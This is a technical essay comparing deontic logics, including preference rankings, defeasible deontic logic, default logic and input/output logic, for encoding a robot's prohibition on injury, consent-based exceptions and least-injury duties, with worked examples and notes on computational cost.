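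A designer can also ask whether the clause's condition could hold while the robot obeyed the prohibition. This is the compatibility condition in plain words, and a person answering it will use background knowledge that the formal test leaves out. A patient's consent is compatible with obedience because the patient can consent and never have the operation, whereas any injury by the robot, even a slight one, breaches the prohibition.

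Another check, which a program can run, is to delete the clause and go through a list of test cases. If the deletion creates new violations, the clause was working as an exception. Deleting the consent exception makes the agreed incision a violation, whereas the careless blow is a violation with or without the least-injury duty.

It also helps to name the rule a clause is an exception to, because the same clause can apply after a breach of a different rule. "If the robot has injured someone, it must photograph the wound" applies after a breach of the ban on injury. If the hospital also forbids robots to photograph patients, the clause is an exception to that ban. Prakken and Sergot discuss a similar clash between a ban on offering cigarettes and the rule that a killer should offer the victim one first. They point out that those who regulate violations normally still have to respect the other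 rules in force, so the hospital should say explicitly that the photograph is allowed.

Duties that follow a breach can also have exceptions. In another of Prakken and Sergot's examples, someone has mentioned a friend's personal problem when they should have kept quiet, and they have reasons both to apologise and to let the matter rest. Similarly, a robot that has knocked over a bystander ought to help them up, unless they may have a spinal injury. That exception cancels the duty to help them up, but the robot has still violated the ban on injuring them.

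## Writing the rule as a ranking of outcomes

Ranking outcomes from better to worse makes the prohibition on injury consistent with the duty to injure as little as possible, while still counting any injury as a breach. In its classical form, however, the ranking also makes it wrong for a patient to consent to surgery. The available repairs compute the ranking from the rules, and the most complete one also requires information about what is normal.

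### Three outcomes in a corridor

Bengt Hansson introduced this semantics in 1969 and David Lewis developed it in 1974. O(B/A) is true when B holds in all the best A-worlds, meaning those that no other A-world outranks. The permission P(B/A) is true when B holds in at least one of them. OB is short for O(B/⊤), so it is true when B holds in all the best worlds, as in SDL.

In the corridor, avoiding the visitor ranks above a light bump, and a light bump ranks above a hard one, so O¬i and O(m/i) are both true. If the robot does hit the visitor, the ranking stays the same, so O¬i is still true. The breach is represented by O¬i and i both being true.

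Forrester's version of the duty, O(g/i), is also true here. It causes no contradiction, because the semantics has no general rule of factual detachment, which would derive Og from O(g/i) and i. The semantics could not include such a rule, because O(i/i) is true whenever injury is possible, since i holds in every i-world. The rule would then derive a duty to injure from every injury. Deontic detachment is valid, so a robot that ought to injure nobody also ought not to call the surgeon. The duty to call after an injury, O(c/i), stays conditional and does not conflict with this prohibition.

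Prakken and Sergot read O(m/i) as an obligation within a context. It guides an agent who treats the injury as settled, but treating it as settled does not excuse the agent. Restricted factual detachment also holds here, with necessity replacing settledness, so □i and O(m/i) together yield Om. If a planner deletes every outcome it can no longer reach, only worlds with an injury remain once a collision is inevitable, and O¬i becomes false. The robot's log must therefore include the ranking from before the deletion.

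There may also be no best world with an injury, because if the arm can always press a little more softly, every injury has a milder alternative. Prakken and Sergot give a truth condition for such cases, under which O(B/A) holds if some world where A and B are both true is better than every world where A is true and B is false. "If you injure someone, use less than five newtons" can then be true even though there is no smallest force that injures.

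### How consent becomes forbidden

In this semantics, O¬i does not imply O(¬i/A) for every A, so a general duty can apparently lapse in special circumstances. Some philosophers took this as a sign that Hansson and Lewis had found a logic of rules with exceptions, but the case of consent is a problem for that reading.

Let s stand for "the person has consented to surgery", and suppose for simplicity that the only injury the robot can cause is the surgical incision. The rules are O¬i, which forbids injury, and O(i/s), which requires the incision if the person has consented to surgery.

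1. Suppose some best world contains consent.
2. By O¬i, that world contains no injury.
3. No world at all beats it, so no world with consent beats it. It is therefore one of the best s-worlds.
4. By O(i/s), it contains an injury, which contradicts line 2.

So no best world contains consent, and O¬s holds. The result is the prohibited exception, in which the patient ought not to consent even though nobody wrote a rule against it.

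Weakening the second rule to P(i/s), so that consent only permits the incision, still implies O¬s if the ranking is total, meaning that any two worlds are comparable. All the best worlds in a total ranking are equally good, so if one of them contained consent, the best s-worlds would all be among the best worlds overall. P(i/s) requires an injury in at least one of these s-worlds, but O¬i rules out injury in any of the best worlds, so none of the best worlds can contain consent.

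The principle at work is one of Lewis's, which Prakken and Sergot discuss: if A is permitted and B is obligatory, then B is obligatory given A. A robot needs such inferences. For example, if crowded corridors are permitted, the ban on injury should hold in them. But the principle also applies to consent. If consenting to surgery is permitted, the ban still holds when a patient consents, and the only way to avoid this result is to deny that consent is permitted.

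Prakken and Sergot think the assumption that any two worlds are comparable is too strong. Without it, the permission version of the derivation fails. A counterexample has three worlds: one with no consent and no injury, one with consent but no operation, and one with consent and the agreed operation. The first is better than the third, and the second is comparable with neither. The best worlds are then the first two, so O¬i holds and consent is permitted. Neither of the two worlds with consent is better than the other, so P(i/s) also holds.

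This only partly succeeds. For O¬i to be true, some world must rank above every world with an injury, so the world with the agreed operation is still less than ideal. Both i and O¬i are true in that world, so the check that recorded the breach in the corridor also records a breach by the surgeon. The version with O(i/s) does not improve at all, because its derivation never relied on comparing two arbitrary worlds.

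Partial rankings can also allow obligations to conflict. *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic* (Goble 2003) uses a semantics that does not require a best world. Under this semantics, total rankings give SDL, while allowing every ranking gives a weaker logic in which obligations can conflict. With the "all the best worlds" condition used above, axiom D still holds as long as best worlds exist.

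### Horty's asparagus

The etiquette example that bans eating with your fingers but requires it for asparagus comes from John Horty. His 1993 version also requires a napkin on your lap. A diner served asparagus should conclude that the napkin rule still applies but the ban on fingers does not. Without the asparagus rule, the ban should cover asparagus too.

The derivation just given shows that the classical semantics makes being served asparagus forbidden. Horty (2014), in *Deontic Modals*, objects that a plate of cold asparagus hardly seems a reason to start considering non-ideal worlds. The same objection applies to a signed consent form. Horty doubted that techniques for factual defaults could fix this and had not seen it done, but could not prove that they would fail.

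The result is less surprising given the purpose of the semantics. Hansson described conditional obligations as "secondary, reparational obligations", which tell people what to do after they have violated a primary one. A ranking of this kind can make a prohibition give way only by moving down to worse worlds, which is right for a careless blow but wrong for an operation.

### Computing the ranking from the rules

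Delgrande's *A Preference-Based Approach to Defeasible Deontic Inference* (2020) starts with the rules and derives the ranking from them. One world is at least as good as another if every rule that counts as violated in the first also counts as violated in the second. A broken rule does not count as violated if a more specific, conflicting rule applies. In one of its examples, a first-aid agent should give water to an overheated person, but not to one who is barely conscious and might inhale it. Withholding water from the barely conscious person breaks the first rule, but this does not count as a violation because the second rule is more specific.

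Under the rules "do not injure" and "given consent, make the incision", an outcome violates neither rule if the patient does not consent and is not injured, or if the patient consents and has the operation. These two outcomes tie for best, so consent is not forbidden. Cutting someone without consent violates the first rule, and leaving a consenting patient untreated violates the second.

The method can also express consent as a permission. Delgrande writes "given s, i is permitted" as the rule "if s and i, then i". Nobody can violate this rule, but it overrides the ban whenever a consenting patient is cut. Injury without consent is then the only outcome ranked below the others, which is the purpose of the consent exception.

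Parent objects that Delgrande avoids forbidding the exception only by losing the general obligation not to injure. One of the best worlds now contains an injury, so O¬i is false. This loss is an instance of the drowning effect. It shows in Delgrande's method for computing conclusions, which rewrites each rule to exclude the conditions of the rules that override it, so the ban becomes "if there is no consent, there is no injury".

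The objection is fair, but it matters less for guiding a robot than for inspecting its code. Delgrande set out to find the best attainable outcome, not to say what is obligatory. The careless blow still violates a rule and ranks below the alternatives, and a robot that knows it has no consent will conclude that it should injure nobody. But an inspector who asks whether the code forbids injury will find that it does not.

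The wording of the least-injury duty poses a more practical danger. If the designer writes it as "if i, then i and m", it overrides the ban, because Delgrande's definition of overriding lacks the compatibility condition. A gentle assault then ranks as high as no assault. Writing "if i, then m" avoids this, as does Delgrande's own encoding of the gentle murder, which uses unrelated symbols for murder and gentleness.

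### Two orderings

Parent's system keeps Delgrande's ranking of worlds by how ideal they are and adds a separate ranking by how normal they are. The designer supplies obligations, hard facts such as "minimal injury is injury", and statements of the form A ⇒ B, which mean "if A, then normally B". The rest follows in five steps.

1. *Find the violations.* The three conditions for overriding, and the definition of violation that goes with them, determine which obligations each world violates.
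2. *Rank by ideality.* One world is at least as ideal as another if its set of violated obligations is included in the other's.
3. *Rank by normality.* The system sorts the normality statements by how specific they are, then counts how many each world falsifies. The most specific statements count first, and the less specific ones only break ties. A world where a diner at a restaurant has no asparagus is thus odder than one where the diner has it, if people normally don't eat asparagus but normally do at restaurants.
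4. *Evaluate obligations.* O(B/A) is true if, among the most normal worlds with A and B, there is one that no most normal world with A but not B equals or beats in ideality.
5. *Draw conclusions.* A conclusion follows if it holds in every model whose two rankings come from the designer's rules, wherever the hard facts hold. New rules change the rankings, which makes the logic non-monotonic.

Normality and obligation need separate ranking methods because a well-explained departure from what is normal is still a departure, whereas an agent who follows a valid exception to an obligation has done nothing wrong. Ranking obligations by the method in step 3 would put the agreed operation below no operation, so the exception would again be prohibited.

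### The incision, worked through

Take three obligations: O¬i, O(i/s) and the least-injury duty O(m/i). Add the statement ⊤ ⇒ ¬s, that people have normally not consented to surgery.

| Outcome | Obligations violated | Normal? |
|---|---|---|
| No consent, no injury | None | Yes |
| No consent, minimal injury | O¬i | Yes |
| No consent, greater injury | O¬i and O(m/i) | Yes |
| Consent, minimal incision | None | No |
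| Consent, greater incision | O(m/i) | No |
| Consent, no incision | O(i/s) | No |

The general prohibition, O¬i, holds because the most normal worlds with an injury are those in the second and third rows, and neither is as ideal as the first row. The agreed operation is as ideal as the first row, but it is not among the most normal worlds with an injury, so it is left out of the comparison. If the comparison were not limited to the most normal worlds, O¬i would fail, as it does for Delgrande.

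Consent is not forbidden. O¬s would hold only if some world without consent were more ideal than every most normal world with consent. The minimal incision is a most normal world with consent, and it violates nothing, so it is at least as ideal as any world in the table.

Given consent, the robot ought to make the incision, because the fourth row ranks above the sixth. It still ought to keep the injury minimal, because the fourth row ranks above the fifth. Consent therefore lifts the base prohibition but not the least-injury duty, a combination that a simple exception clause tends to miss.

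O¬i is true in every world of the model, including the one with the agreed operation, where i is also true. A monitor that reports a violation whenever something is both forbidden and done will therefore report every operation. The violation sets in the table identify breaches correctly, so the monitor should use those instead.

### What the rule writer has to call normal

To guarantee that an overridden obligation does not disappear, Parent requires a statement that the condition of each overriding rule is normally false. One such statement, "People have normally not consented to surgery", is true in a hospital corridor but false in an operating theatre. Applying the definitions to other plausible statements shows how much the results depend on which statements are chosen.

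| Stated as normal | What follows about injury in general | Injury without consent |
|---|---|---|
| People have not consented | The robot ought not to injure | Forbidden |
| Nothing | No prohibition | Forbidden |
| People have consented | The robot ought to injure | Forbidden |
| People have not consented, but those the robot injures have | No prohibition | Forbidden |

The third row has a sensible reading, although it is alarming. If everyone the robot meets is a consenting patient, the robot ought to make the incision in normal circumstances.

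Both statements in the fourth row could well be true of a good surgical robot. Together they make the agreed operation the most normal kind of injury, which brings it back into the comparison and removes the general prohibition. Parent's guarantee does not cover this case, because it applies only when the obligation is violated in at least one of the most normal worlds, and here none of those worlds contains an injury. Parent calls fulfilment in normal worlds "arguably a separate issue", but designers of safe robots will often want to say that robots normally injure nobody.

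Adding the robot's location to the condition can also give the wrong answer. Suppose people have normally not consented to an incision, but in an operating theatre they normally have. The general prohibition still holds, but given only that the robot is in a theatre, it ought to make the incision, even though nobody has said that this patient agreed. The logic has turned a fact about most patients into a presumption of consent. Adding "this patient has not consented" to the condition restores the right answer, so the robot should check for consent before using the logic to decide what to do.

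### Permission and other gaps

The example used the obligation O(i/s), but under the rule set consent only permits the procedure. With O(i/s), a robot commits a violation if it does not perform the procedure on a consenting patient, even if a human surgeon has taken over.

Parent's system cannot yet avoid this, because only obligations can override the ban. Delgrande's trick for permissions fails too, because the condition of "if s and i, then i" includes an injury, so the compatibility condition excludes that permission. Parent lists permissions that work as exceptions as a topic for future work. Extending the override conditions to permissions, as in the earlier sorting of clauses, means ignoring the ban wherever a permission's condition, here s, is true. This gives the right results in the model above: the general ban stands, consent is allowed, and the robot may operate or not. However,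 Parent's theorems do not cover the extension.

*From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators* (Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues, 2025) starts from permissions instead. The designer lists what is allowed, and a world is better the more of these allowances it satisfies, with sets again compared by inclusion. Something is prohibited if the rules imply that its opposite is permitted but do not imply that it is too. The paper reports that, in the asparagus example, this keeps the ban on eating with fingers without banning asparagus.

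That result depends on a fact missing from their example, that a diner can avoid both asparagus and eating with the fingers. The allowances "no injury" and "if there is consent, injury" have the same gap. Suppose it is possible to have neither consent nor injury. That outcome satisfies both allowances, so some best world always lacks consent, and "no consent" is permitted. The agreed operation satisfies only the second allowance. In a model with just these two outcomes, the operation is therefore not best, so the rules do not imply that consent is permitted. By the definition, consent is then prohibited.

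Neither Parent's basic ranking nor Delgrande's determines which of two different violations is worse. A world where the robot breaks a bystander's arm and one where it fails to file a report are incomparable, since neither set of violated rules includes the other. Delgrande offers two extensions, numerical weights that let enough minor violations outweigh a major one and ranks under which no number of minor violations can. The base prohibition on injuring people presumably belongs in a high rank. Parent names a priority order among obligations as the main extension still to be made. The difficulty is relating that order to the ideality ranking without losing the results already proved.

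Reasoning with these logics takes a lot of computation in the worst case. Delgrande proves that deciding whether a conclusion follows is complete for a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which is presumably harder than the problems that ordinary satisfiability solvers handle. Parent places a simplified version of the two-ordering system, which uses Hansson's truth condition and has no normality statements, in the same class. That bound comes from a translation into constrained input/output logic, which works with explicit norms instead of rankings, and it does not extend to the full system. For Ciabattoni and colleagues' logic, checking validity is PSPACE-complete. These results don't matter for a table of six outcomes, but twenty independent yes-or-no facts give about a million worlds. No one has yet mechanised Parent's full system in a proof assistant, so a designer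 who wants to use it now has to compute the rankings with their own code.

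## Writing the rule in defeasible deontic logic

In defeasible deontic logic, the designer writes rules, states which rule takes priority when two conflict, and lists the facts of the case, rather than ranking worlds. A program then works out what is obligatory and what is permitted. Guido Governatori, Antonino Rotolo and their colleagues built the logic on Donald Nute's defeasible logic, mostly with contracts and statutes in mind. With three rules and one priority, it handles both the careless blow and the consented incision correctly. But the designer has to get every priority right and express every conclusion as a very simple sentence.

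### Facts, rules and priorities

In *Avoiding pragmatic oddity*, Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo (2022) divide what the designer writes into facts, rules and a superiority relation. Facts are undisputed statements, such as "the arm has struck someone". Each is a literal, meaning a simple sentence or its negation.

The arrow ⇒ marks a defeasible rule. (Parent uses the same arrow for statements about what is normal.) Besides strict and defeasible rules, the designer can write defeaters, which can block a conclusion but never establish one. For example, a defeater could block a robot's duty to stay at its post when a fire alarm sounds, without obliging the robot to leave.

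Rules also differ in their kind of conclusion. Some establish further facts, such as "if a blade breaks the skin, that is an injury". Others create obligations or permissions. In the 2022 paper's example, vehicles must stop at a red light, but a second rule permits emergency vehicles not to stop. When both rules apply, the second overrides the first because the superiority relation ranks it higher.

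As before, i stands for "the robot injures a person", m for "the robot causes as little injury as it can", and s for "the person has consented to surgery".

- Ban: ⇒ O¬i
- Least-injury rule: i ⇒ Om
- Consent rule: s ⇒ Pi
- Priority: the consent rule beats the ban

The ban has nothing to the left of its arrow because it has no conditions.

### The proof procedure

A proof that something is obligatory has three steps.

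1. Find a rule with that conclusion whose conditions all hold. Such a rule is applicable.
2. List the attackers, which are the rules with the opposite conclusion.
3. Show that each attacker either has a condition that fails or loses to a stronger applicable rule.

*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) specifies which rules can attack which. A rule that permits injury and a rule that forbids it attack each other. Two permissions never attack each other, because a robot may be free either to do something or not to do it. An attacker blocks the conclusion unless some rule beats it, even if the attacker is no stronger than the rule in step 1. The rule that beats the attacker can be different from the one in step 1, as long as it supports the same side.

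When every attempt at a proof fails, the program marks the conclusion as refuted, and other rules can use that refutation as a condition.

### The careless blow and the consented incision

For the careless blow, the only fact is i.

*Is the injury forbidden?*

1. The ban has no conditions, so it is applicable.
2. Its only attacker is the consent rule.
3. The consent rule needs s, which is not among the facts, so it is inapplicable.

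The program therefore derives O¬i. Since i is a fact, the robot has violated the ban.

*Must the robot minimise the injury?*

1. The least-injury rule needs i, which is a fact.
2. No rule has the conclusion ¬m, so there are no attackers.

Om follows as well, so a hard blow breaks a second obligation.

For the consented incision, the facts are i and s.

*Is the injury forbidden?*

1. The ban is applicable.
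2. Its attacker is the consent rule.
3. The consent rule is now applicable, and no rule against injury beats it.

The program refutes O¬i.

*Is the injury permitted?*

1. The consent rule is applicable.
2. Its attacker is the ban.
3. The ban is applicable, but the consent rule beats it.

Pi follows. The proof of Om is the same as for the careless blow, so the robot still has to keep the cut small.

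Consent is not forbidden, because the program can derive O¬s only from a rule with that conclusion, and there is no such rule. Adding the consent rule does not remove the ban, because O¬i still follows when the list of facts is empty. Unlike in Parent's model, a monitor can detect violations here by checking whether something is both forbidden and done.

The procedure treats a condition as unmet if the fact it requires is missing. A robot that has lost the consent form will therefore conclude that it must not cut, which is the safer mistake. But a robot whose sensors miss a blow will record no violation and no duty to minimise the harm. A robot that has not yet moved will also record neither, so to choose a plan, it has to run the procedure on the facts it predicts for each plan rather than on the facts so far.

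Designers can also write exceptions to exceptions, "and so forth" (*Stable Normative Explanations*, 2023). Suppose a hospital wants no surgery while the operating theatre is on emergency power. Without editing any old rules, it can add the rule "on emergency power, do not injure" and give it priority over the consent rule. When the facts include i, s and emergency power, the new rule applies and beats the consent rule, its only attacker, so O¬i can be derived again.

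### The two paradoxes again

Forrester's contradiction relied on closure under consequence, which defeasible deontic logic lacks. The designer can write the least-injury rule as i ⇒ Og, where g means "the robot injures a person, but as little as it can". The program will then derive O¬i and Og, but not Oi.

One worry is that the robot then cannot infer "do not crush a hand" from "do not injure". *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning* (Governatori and Mullins 2019) discusses a similar worry about a law against camping on public streets at any time. Lou Goble argued that a camper could hardly defend himself by saying that the law never mentioned Thursday night. John Broome replied that the camper has broken the law against camping at any time, and that no separate law about Thursdays is needed. Governatori and Mullins side with Broome. His reply works well for a robot that checks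 its predictions. If crushing a hand counts as an injury under one of the fact-establishing rules, a plan that crushes a hand leads to i, which breaks the ban.

Governatori and Mullins also suggest a defeasible rule for people who want the inference anyway. If X ought to be so and X implies Y, then Y ought to be so, unless a stronger rule opposes it. With g, this rule brings back a conflict. Injuring nobody implies not injuring anybody gently, so O¬i yields O¬g, which opposes Og. Their example has the same structure, with a ban on fires in a forest and a duty on park rangers to light their fires with a gas burner. They would use priorities to resolve the conflict. If the ban on injury ranks higher, a robot that is already hurting someone loses its duty to be gentle. The version with m avoids this because m is compatible with injuring nobody.

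The outcome of Chisholm's puzzle depends on how the designer writes "if you injure no one, do not call the surgeon". If the rule is ¬i ⇒ O¬c, its condition fails after an injury, so the only conclusion about calling is Oc. If the rule is O¬i ⇒ O¬c, its condition is an obligation that still holds after the injury, so this rule and i ⇒ Oc both apply and block each other. The robot then has no duty either to call or not to call until somebody ranks i ⇒ Oc higher. The designer therefore chooses between factual detachment (the first form) and deontic detachment (the second) for each rule.

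### One chain or two rules

The compensation operator ⊗ puts a ban and its follow-up duty into a single rule, here ⇒ O(¬i ⊗ m). The program first tries to prove O¬i in the usual way. It considers the second link, m, only if it has proved O¬i and the robot has broken that obligation. To prove Om, it must then overcome any rules that attack it. Longer chains work the same way, and breaking the last link is a violation that nothing compensates.

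The two versions of the logic differ on when an obligation counts as broken. The 2022 version requires a proof of i, while the 2012 definition requires only that ¬i be missing from the facts. The 2012 definition suits a duty to pay a bill, because no record of a payment usually means that nobody paid. But a robot's log will normally list the injuries the robot caused, not the ones it avoided. With a chain such as "no injury ⊗ dress the wound", the 2012 definition would oblige a robot to dress a wound even when nobody is hurt, unless the designer adds ¬i to the facts in every such case.

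After the careless blow, the chain yields O¬i and Om, as the two separate rules do. But according to Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, a robot that struck lightly has complied with the norm under the chain, though "to a lower degree" than if it had hurt nobody. Under separate rules, it has violated one norm and complied with the other, so the case as a whole is not compliant.

They defend the chain with a commercial example. A contract requires a customer to pay within seven days, or failing that, to pay with 5% interest, or failing that, to pay with 10% interest. In their view, a customer who fails to meet the first two obligations but pays with 10% interest has still complied with the contract. If three separate rules replaced the chain, the same customer would have committed two violations.

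This makes sense when the later links are prices that both parties agreed on. It is less convincing for their other example, an Australian statute against credit activity without a licence, where the second link is a civil penalty of 2,000 units. The same section also makes the offence punishable by two years in prison, so it seems odd to say that an unlicensed lender who paid the civil penalty has complied.

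For a ban on injury, the chain is a mistake. A planner that looks for compliant plans would accept either a route that avoids the visitor in the corridor or a shorter one that bumps them lightly. The designer could have the planner treat anything below full compliance as a breach, but separate rules give that result without the extra instruction. The chain also yields no duty to minimise when consent has lifted the ban, because the program never reaches the second link.

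Waldner and colleagues chose this logic partly because an agent can break an obligation and "still remain within the law". Even so, they wrote the ban on their robot arm entering a forbidden grid cell twice, once by itself and once in a chain whose second link is an obligation to leave the cell. The separate copy keeps the breach visible. Because there are two copies, their permission to enter the cell needs a priority over each.

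### Dressing a wound that ought not to exist

Let w stand for "the robot dresses the wound it caused", and add the rule i ⇒ Ow. After the careless blow, O¬i and Ow both hold, and each is reasonable. Combining them gives O(¬i ∧ w), a duty to injure nobody and to dress the resulting wound. This is the pragmatic oddity, which one of the SDL translations of Chisholm's puzzle also produced. Prakken and Sergot's original example has a ban on dogs and a duty to put up a warning sign if there is a dog, which together require a sign and no dog.

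Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo see nothing odd in the two obligations holding at once. The combined obligation troubles them because nobody can comply with it. If a robot's planner takes O(¬i ∧ w) as a goal, no plan achieves it, and the planner may return nothing even though the bystander is bleeding.

One solution is never to combine obligations, and the 2012 system cannot combine them. But some combinations are useful. For example, a robot that ought to keep a wound clean and ought to keep it covered should look for a way to do both. The 2022 repair therefore allows a combination only if neither obligation depends on a breach of the other.

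An earlier version of the repair checked this using the order of the steps in a proof. It did not allow O¬i to be combined with Ow if i appeared before Ow, as i must when Ow depends on the injury. But the order can be arbitrary, and the result could change with it. Suppose the robot has to call a nurse after injuring someone, and also at eight every evening. At eight, the combination is allowed if the duty to call is derived from the evening rule before the injury appears in the proof, but blocked if the injury appears first.

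In the 2022 version, the program tests O(¬i ∧ w) by removing the breach, i, from the facts, removing every rule that concludes i, and deriving the obligations again. Ow no longer follows, so the program rejects the combination. The obligation to call the nurse in the evening still follows after the same deletion. The program also runs the test in reverse, deleting any failure to call and checking whether O¬i still follows. It does, so the robot ought to injure nobody and call the nurse.

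The test also finds indirect dependence. The duty to dress the wound might depend on bleeding, which is inferred from the injury. Or the injury might only remove an obstacle to the duty. For example, a robot might be forbidden to touch wounds while it is on cleaning duty, with a defeater that suspends cleaning duty after an injury. Deleting the injury leaves the ban in force, and the ban blocks the duty to dress the wound, so the test detects the dependence.

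If a robot must report to its supervisor after hurting someone or after leaving its post, and it has done both, then it ought to hurt nobody and report, because leaving its post would still require a report. By the same reasoning, it ought to stay at its post and report. But it does not follow that it ought to hurt nobody, stay at its post and report, because if it had done neither, it would have no duty to report.

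The repair depends on the designer recording what caused what. Suppose the robot's arm causes an open wound, but its camera supplies "there is an open wound" as a separate fact, and a rule requires the robot to dress open wounds. Deleting i leaves that fact in place, so the duty to dress the wound survives and the oddity returns. For the deletion to work, the theory must derive the wound from the injury rather than take it as a separate observation.

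### Speed and software

Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues prove that their algorithm derives all the obligations and permissions in linear time. They measure the size of a rule set as the number of rules plus the number of literal occurrences. The three injury rules contain five literal occurrences, so their size is eight. Once the algorithm settles a literal, it deletes that literal from the rules. It can delete each occurrence only once, so the total work grows in proportion to the size. Each further yes-or-no fact adds a little to the size, whereas it doubles the number of worlds that a ranking method must sort. The 2022 test for combined obligations requires deriving conclusions again from reduced rule sets, but the running time remains polynomial.

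Programmers have implemented Nute's kind of logic since the 1990s. *Defeasible Reasoning via Datalog¬* (2021) names d-Prolog, which runs inside the programming language Prolog, as the first such system, and lists Delores and SPINdle among the later ones. *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic* (Governatori, 2024) presents a version for answer set programming and tests its performance on a recent set of benchmarks. This version is a meta-program, a general program that contains the proof procedure and reads the designer's rules as data.

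The meta-program is useful because ordinary answer set programming has no priorities between rules. Calegari and colleagues (2019), in *Defeasible Systems in Legal Reasoning*, gave a standard solver conflicting rules about a doctor who harms a patient, and got no result. They could derive that the doctor was not liable only after writing the exception into the conditions of the rule about harm. A hospital that wrote its injury ban directly in answer set programming would have to edit the ban for every new exception. With the meta-program, it can add a rule and a priority instead.

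Waldner and colleagues used the 2024 implementation, which took 16.6 milliseconds for each decision about what the rules required. That is fast enough even when a falling patient will hit the floor in a second, if the planner and sensors are also fast enough.

### Writing the priorities by hand

Parent's and Delgrande's systems work out from the rules which one is more specific. Here the designer has to state every priority, and the logic applies it as stated. If someone enters the consent priority backwards, the program will forbid every operation and give a valid proof that each one is forbidden.

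A missing priority is harder to notice. Without it, the ban and the consent rule block each other, so the incision is neither forbidden nor explicitly permitted. Any applicable permission to injure therefore suspends the ban unless somebody has ranked the ban above it. The opposite default would be safer for a robot near people.

Conflicting priorities are worse. If one engineer ranks the consent rule above the ban and another does the reverse, each rule defeats the other when the program tries to prove its conclusion. The program therefore derives both O¬i and Pi, and the operation is both forbidden and permitted. The 2012 paper's consistency guarantee assumes that the priorities contain no cycles. A program can easily check for cycles, and any hospital with more than one rule writer should run this check.

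An unresolved conflict can also affect rules outside it. Governatori and Rotolo, in *Deontic Ambiguities in Legal Reasoning*, argue that the law sometimes requires the doubt to spread to other norms and sometimes requires that it not spread. If it is unclear whether an incision was forbidden, it may also be unclear whether the robot must file the report required after a forbidden injury.

An advantage of writing priorities by hand instead of computing them is that nothing becomes an exception by accident. The separate symbol for "unavoidable" that caused trouble under Parent's definition is harmless here, because the rule's conclusion, Og, doesn't attack O¬i. An inspector can also read the list of priorities and question each one, which is much easier than questioning a ranking of worlds.

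### Conclusions that have to be literals

Rules in this logic can conclude only literals or chains of literals, so the letter i covers every injury to anyone. If one patient has consented and the robot's arm hits a different one, the facts are i and s, and the program concludes that the injury was permitted. The designer needs a separate letter and a separate copy of the three rules for each person. If one patient may have several procedures, each procedure needs its own letters too.

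"Wash the gripper or wear a glove" is not a literal either. The designer can get around this by adding a new letter for "the gripper is hygienic", two rules that derive it from washing and from wearing a glove, and an obligation to be hygienic. The program can then detect a breach if another rule derives "not hygienic" for a gripper that is neither washed nor gloved. But it will not derive that a robot with no access to water ought to wear a glove. The planner has to find that out by trying its options.

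Simple conclusions are sometimes enough. In *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre deliberately apply deontic operators only to the simplest sentences, and report that their system still handles key challenges from the literature on defeasible deontic logic.

A more serious consequence is that the program detects a conflict only between a literal and its negation. If two duties cannot both be met in practice but neither is written as the negation of the other, the program derives both. Governatori and Mullins think this is right, and cite a case in which a shipping company had promised two jobs and then lost one of its two ships. The company could no longer do both, but the court still held it in breach of the contract it abandoned and awarded damages. This approach is sensible for deciding who owes money afterwards, but a robot with one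 free arm and two falling patients would derive a duty to catch each of them, and nothing about which one to catch.

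## Writing the rule in default logic and input/output logic

Default logic and input/output logic also treat norms as rules, but a rule's conclusion can be any sentence, not just a literal. Both select sets of rules that the robot can follow together. After a careless blow, the robot can no longer follow the ban on injury, so the ban stays in these sets only if we ignore the blow when selecting them.

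*What is Input/Output Logic?* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2007) gives a philosophical reason for using rules. People can obey or break a norm, but the norm is neither true nor false. Possible-worlds semantics, however, gives it a truth value in each model.

### Obligations as defaults

A default is a kind of defeasible rule, such as "birds fly". John Horty treats obligations as defaults, some of which have priority over others. "The robot must not injure a person" becomes a default with the conclusion ¬i.

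Horty calls a set of defaults a scenario. A scenario is acceptable if it contains exactly the defaults that pass three tests.

1. The default's premise follows from the facts and the scenario's conclusions.
2. The facts and the scenario's conclusions do not contradict the default's conclusion.
3. No stronger default whose premise holds opposes it.

An extension is everything that follows from the facts together with the conclusions of an acceptable scenario.

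Suppose a patient has consented (s), and a second default says that, given s, the robot makes the incision (i). There are four scenarios.

| Scenario | No priority | Consent default has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Neither default | Rejected, because it omits a usable default | Rejected, for the same reason |
| Ban only | Accepted | Rejected, because the consent default opposes the ban |
| Consent default only | Accepted | Accepted |
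| Both defaults | Rejected, because the conclusions conflict | Rejected, for the same reason |

Without a priority there are two extensions, one containing ¬i and the other i. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever at least one extension supports, and so concludes both that the robot ought to cut and that it ought not to. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what all extensions support, and so finds no obligation either way. If we add the least-injury duty as a default, both extensions contain m, "the robot causes as little injury as it can", because a robot that injures nobody also satisfies m. Even a sceptic can therefore conclude that any cut must be as small as possible. But a sceptic loses the ban on injury whenever a conflict is unresolved. A safer policy for a robot is to injure someone only if no extension forbids it.

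With the priority, the only extension contains i. It does not include the conclusion that the patient ought not to consent, because a default allows inference only from its prerequisite to its conclusion. The general ban still applies when there are no facts, since the only extension then contains ¬i.

The consent default still turns a permission into an obligation to operate. *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) has a better tool, the exclusionary reason, which removes another reason from consideration instead of outweighing it. If consent excludes the ban, the extension contains neither i nor ¬i, so the robot may operate or leave the work to a human surgeon. This is only a weak permission, but the robot can explain it. According to a review of Horty's later book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the reasons for a conclusion are the premises of the defaults used to reach it, so the robot could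 cite the patient's consent as its reason for disregarding the ban.

Default logic handles the careless blow less well. The fact i contradicts the ban's conclusion, so the ban fails the second test and is not applied. The extension contains m, and it also contains i because it includes all the facts. A program that treated everything in the extension as obligatory would conclude that the robot ought to injure the bystander. To find the breach, the program would have to compute the extension again without i.

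### Facts in, obligations out

Input/output logic avoids turning facts into obligations by keeping the two separate. It represents a norm as a pair (a, x), meaning that if a is the case, x ought to be the case.

1. Derive everything that follows from the facts.
2. Collect the conclusion of every norm whose condition is among the results.
3. Derive everything that follows from the collected conclusions.

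Stronger versions can use obligations to trigger further norms, or reason by cases.

The base prohibition is (⊤, ¬i), and the least-injury duty is (i, m). After the careless blow, the input is i, and the output contains ¬i and m but not i. The obligations ¬i and m are consistent, although ¬i contradicts the fact i.

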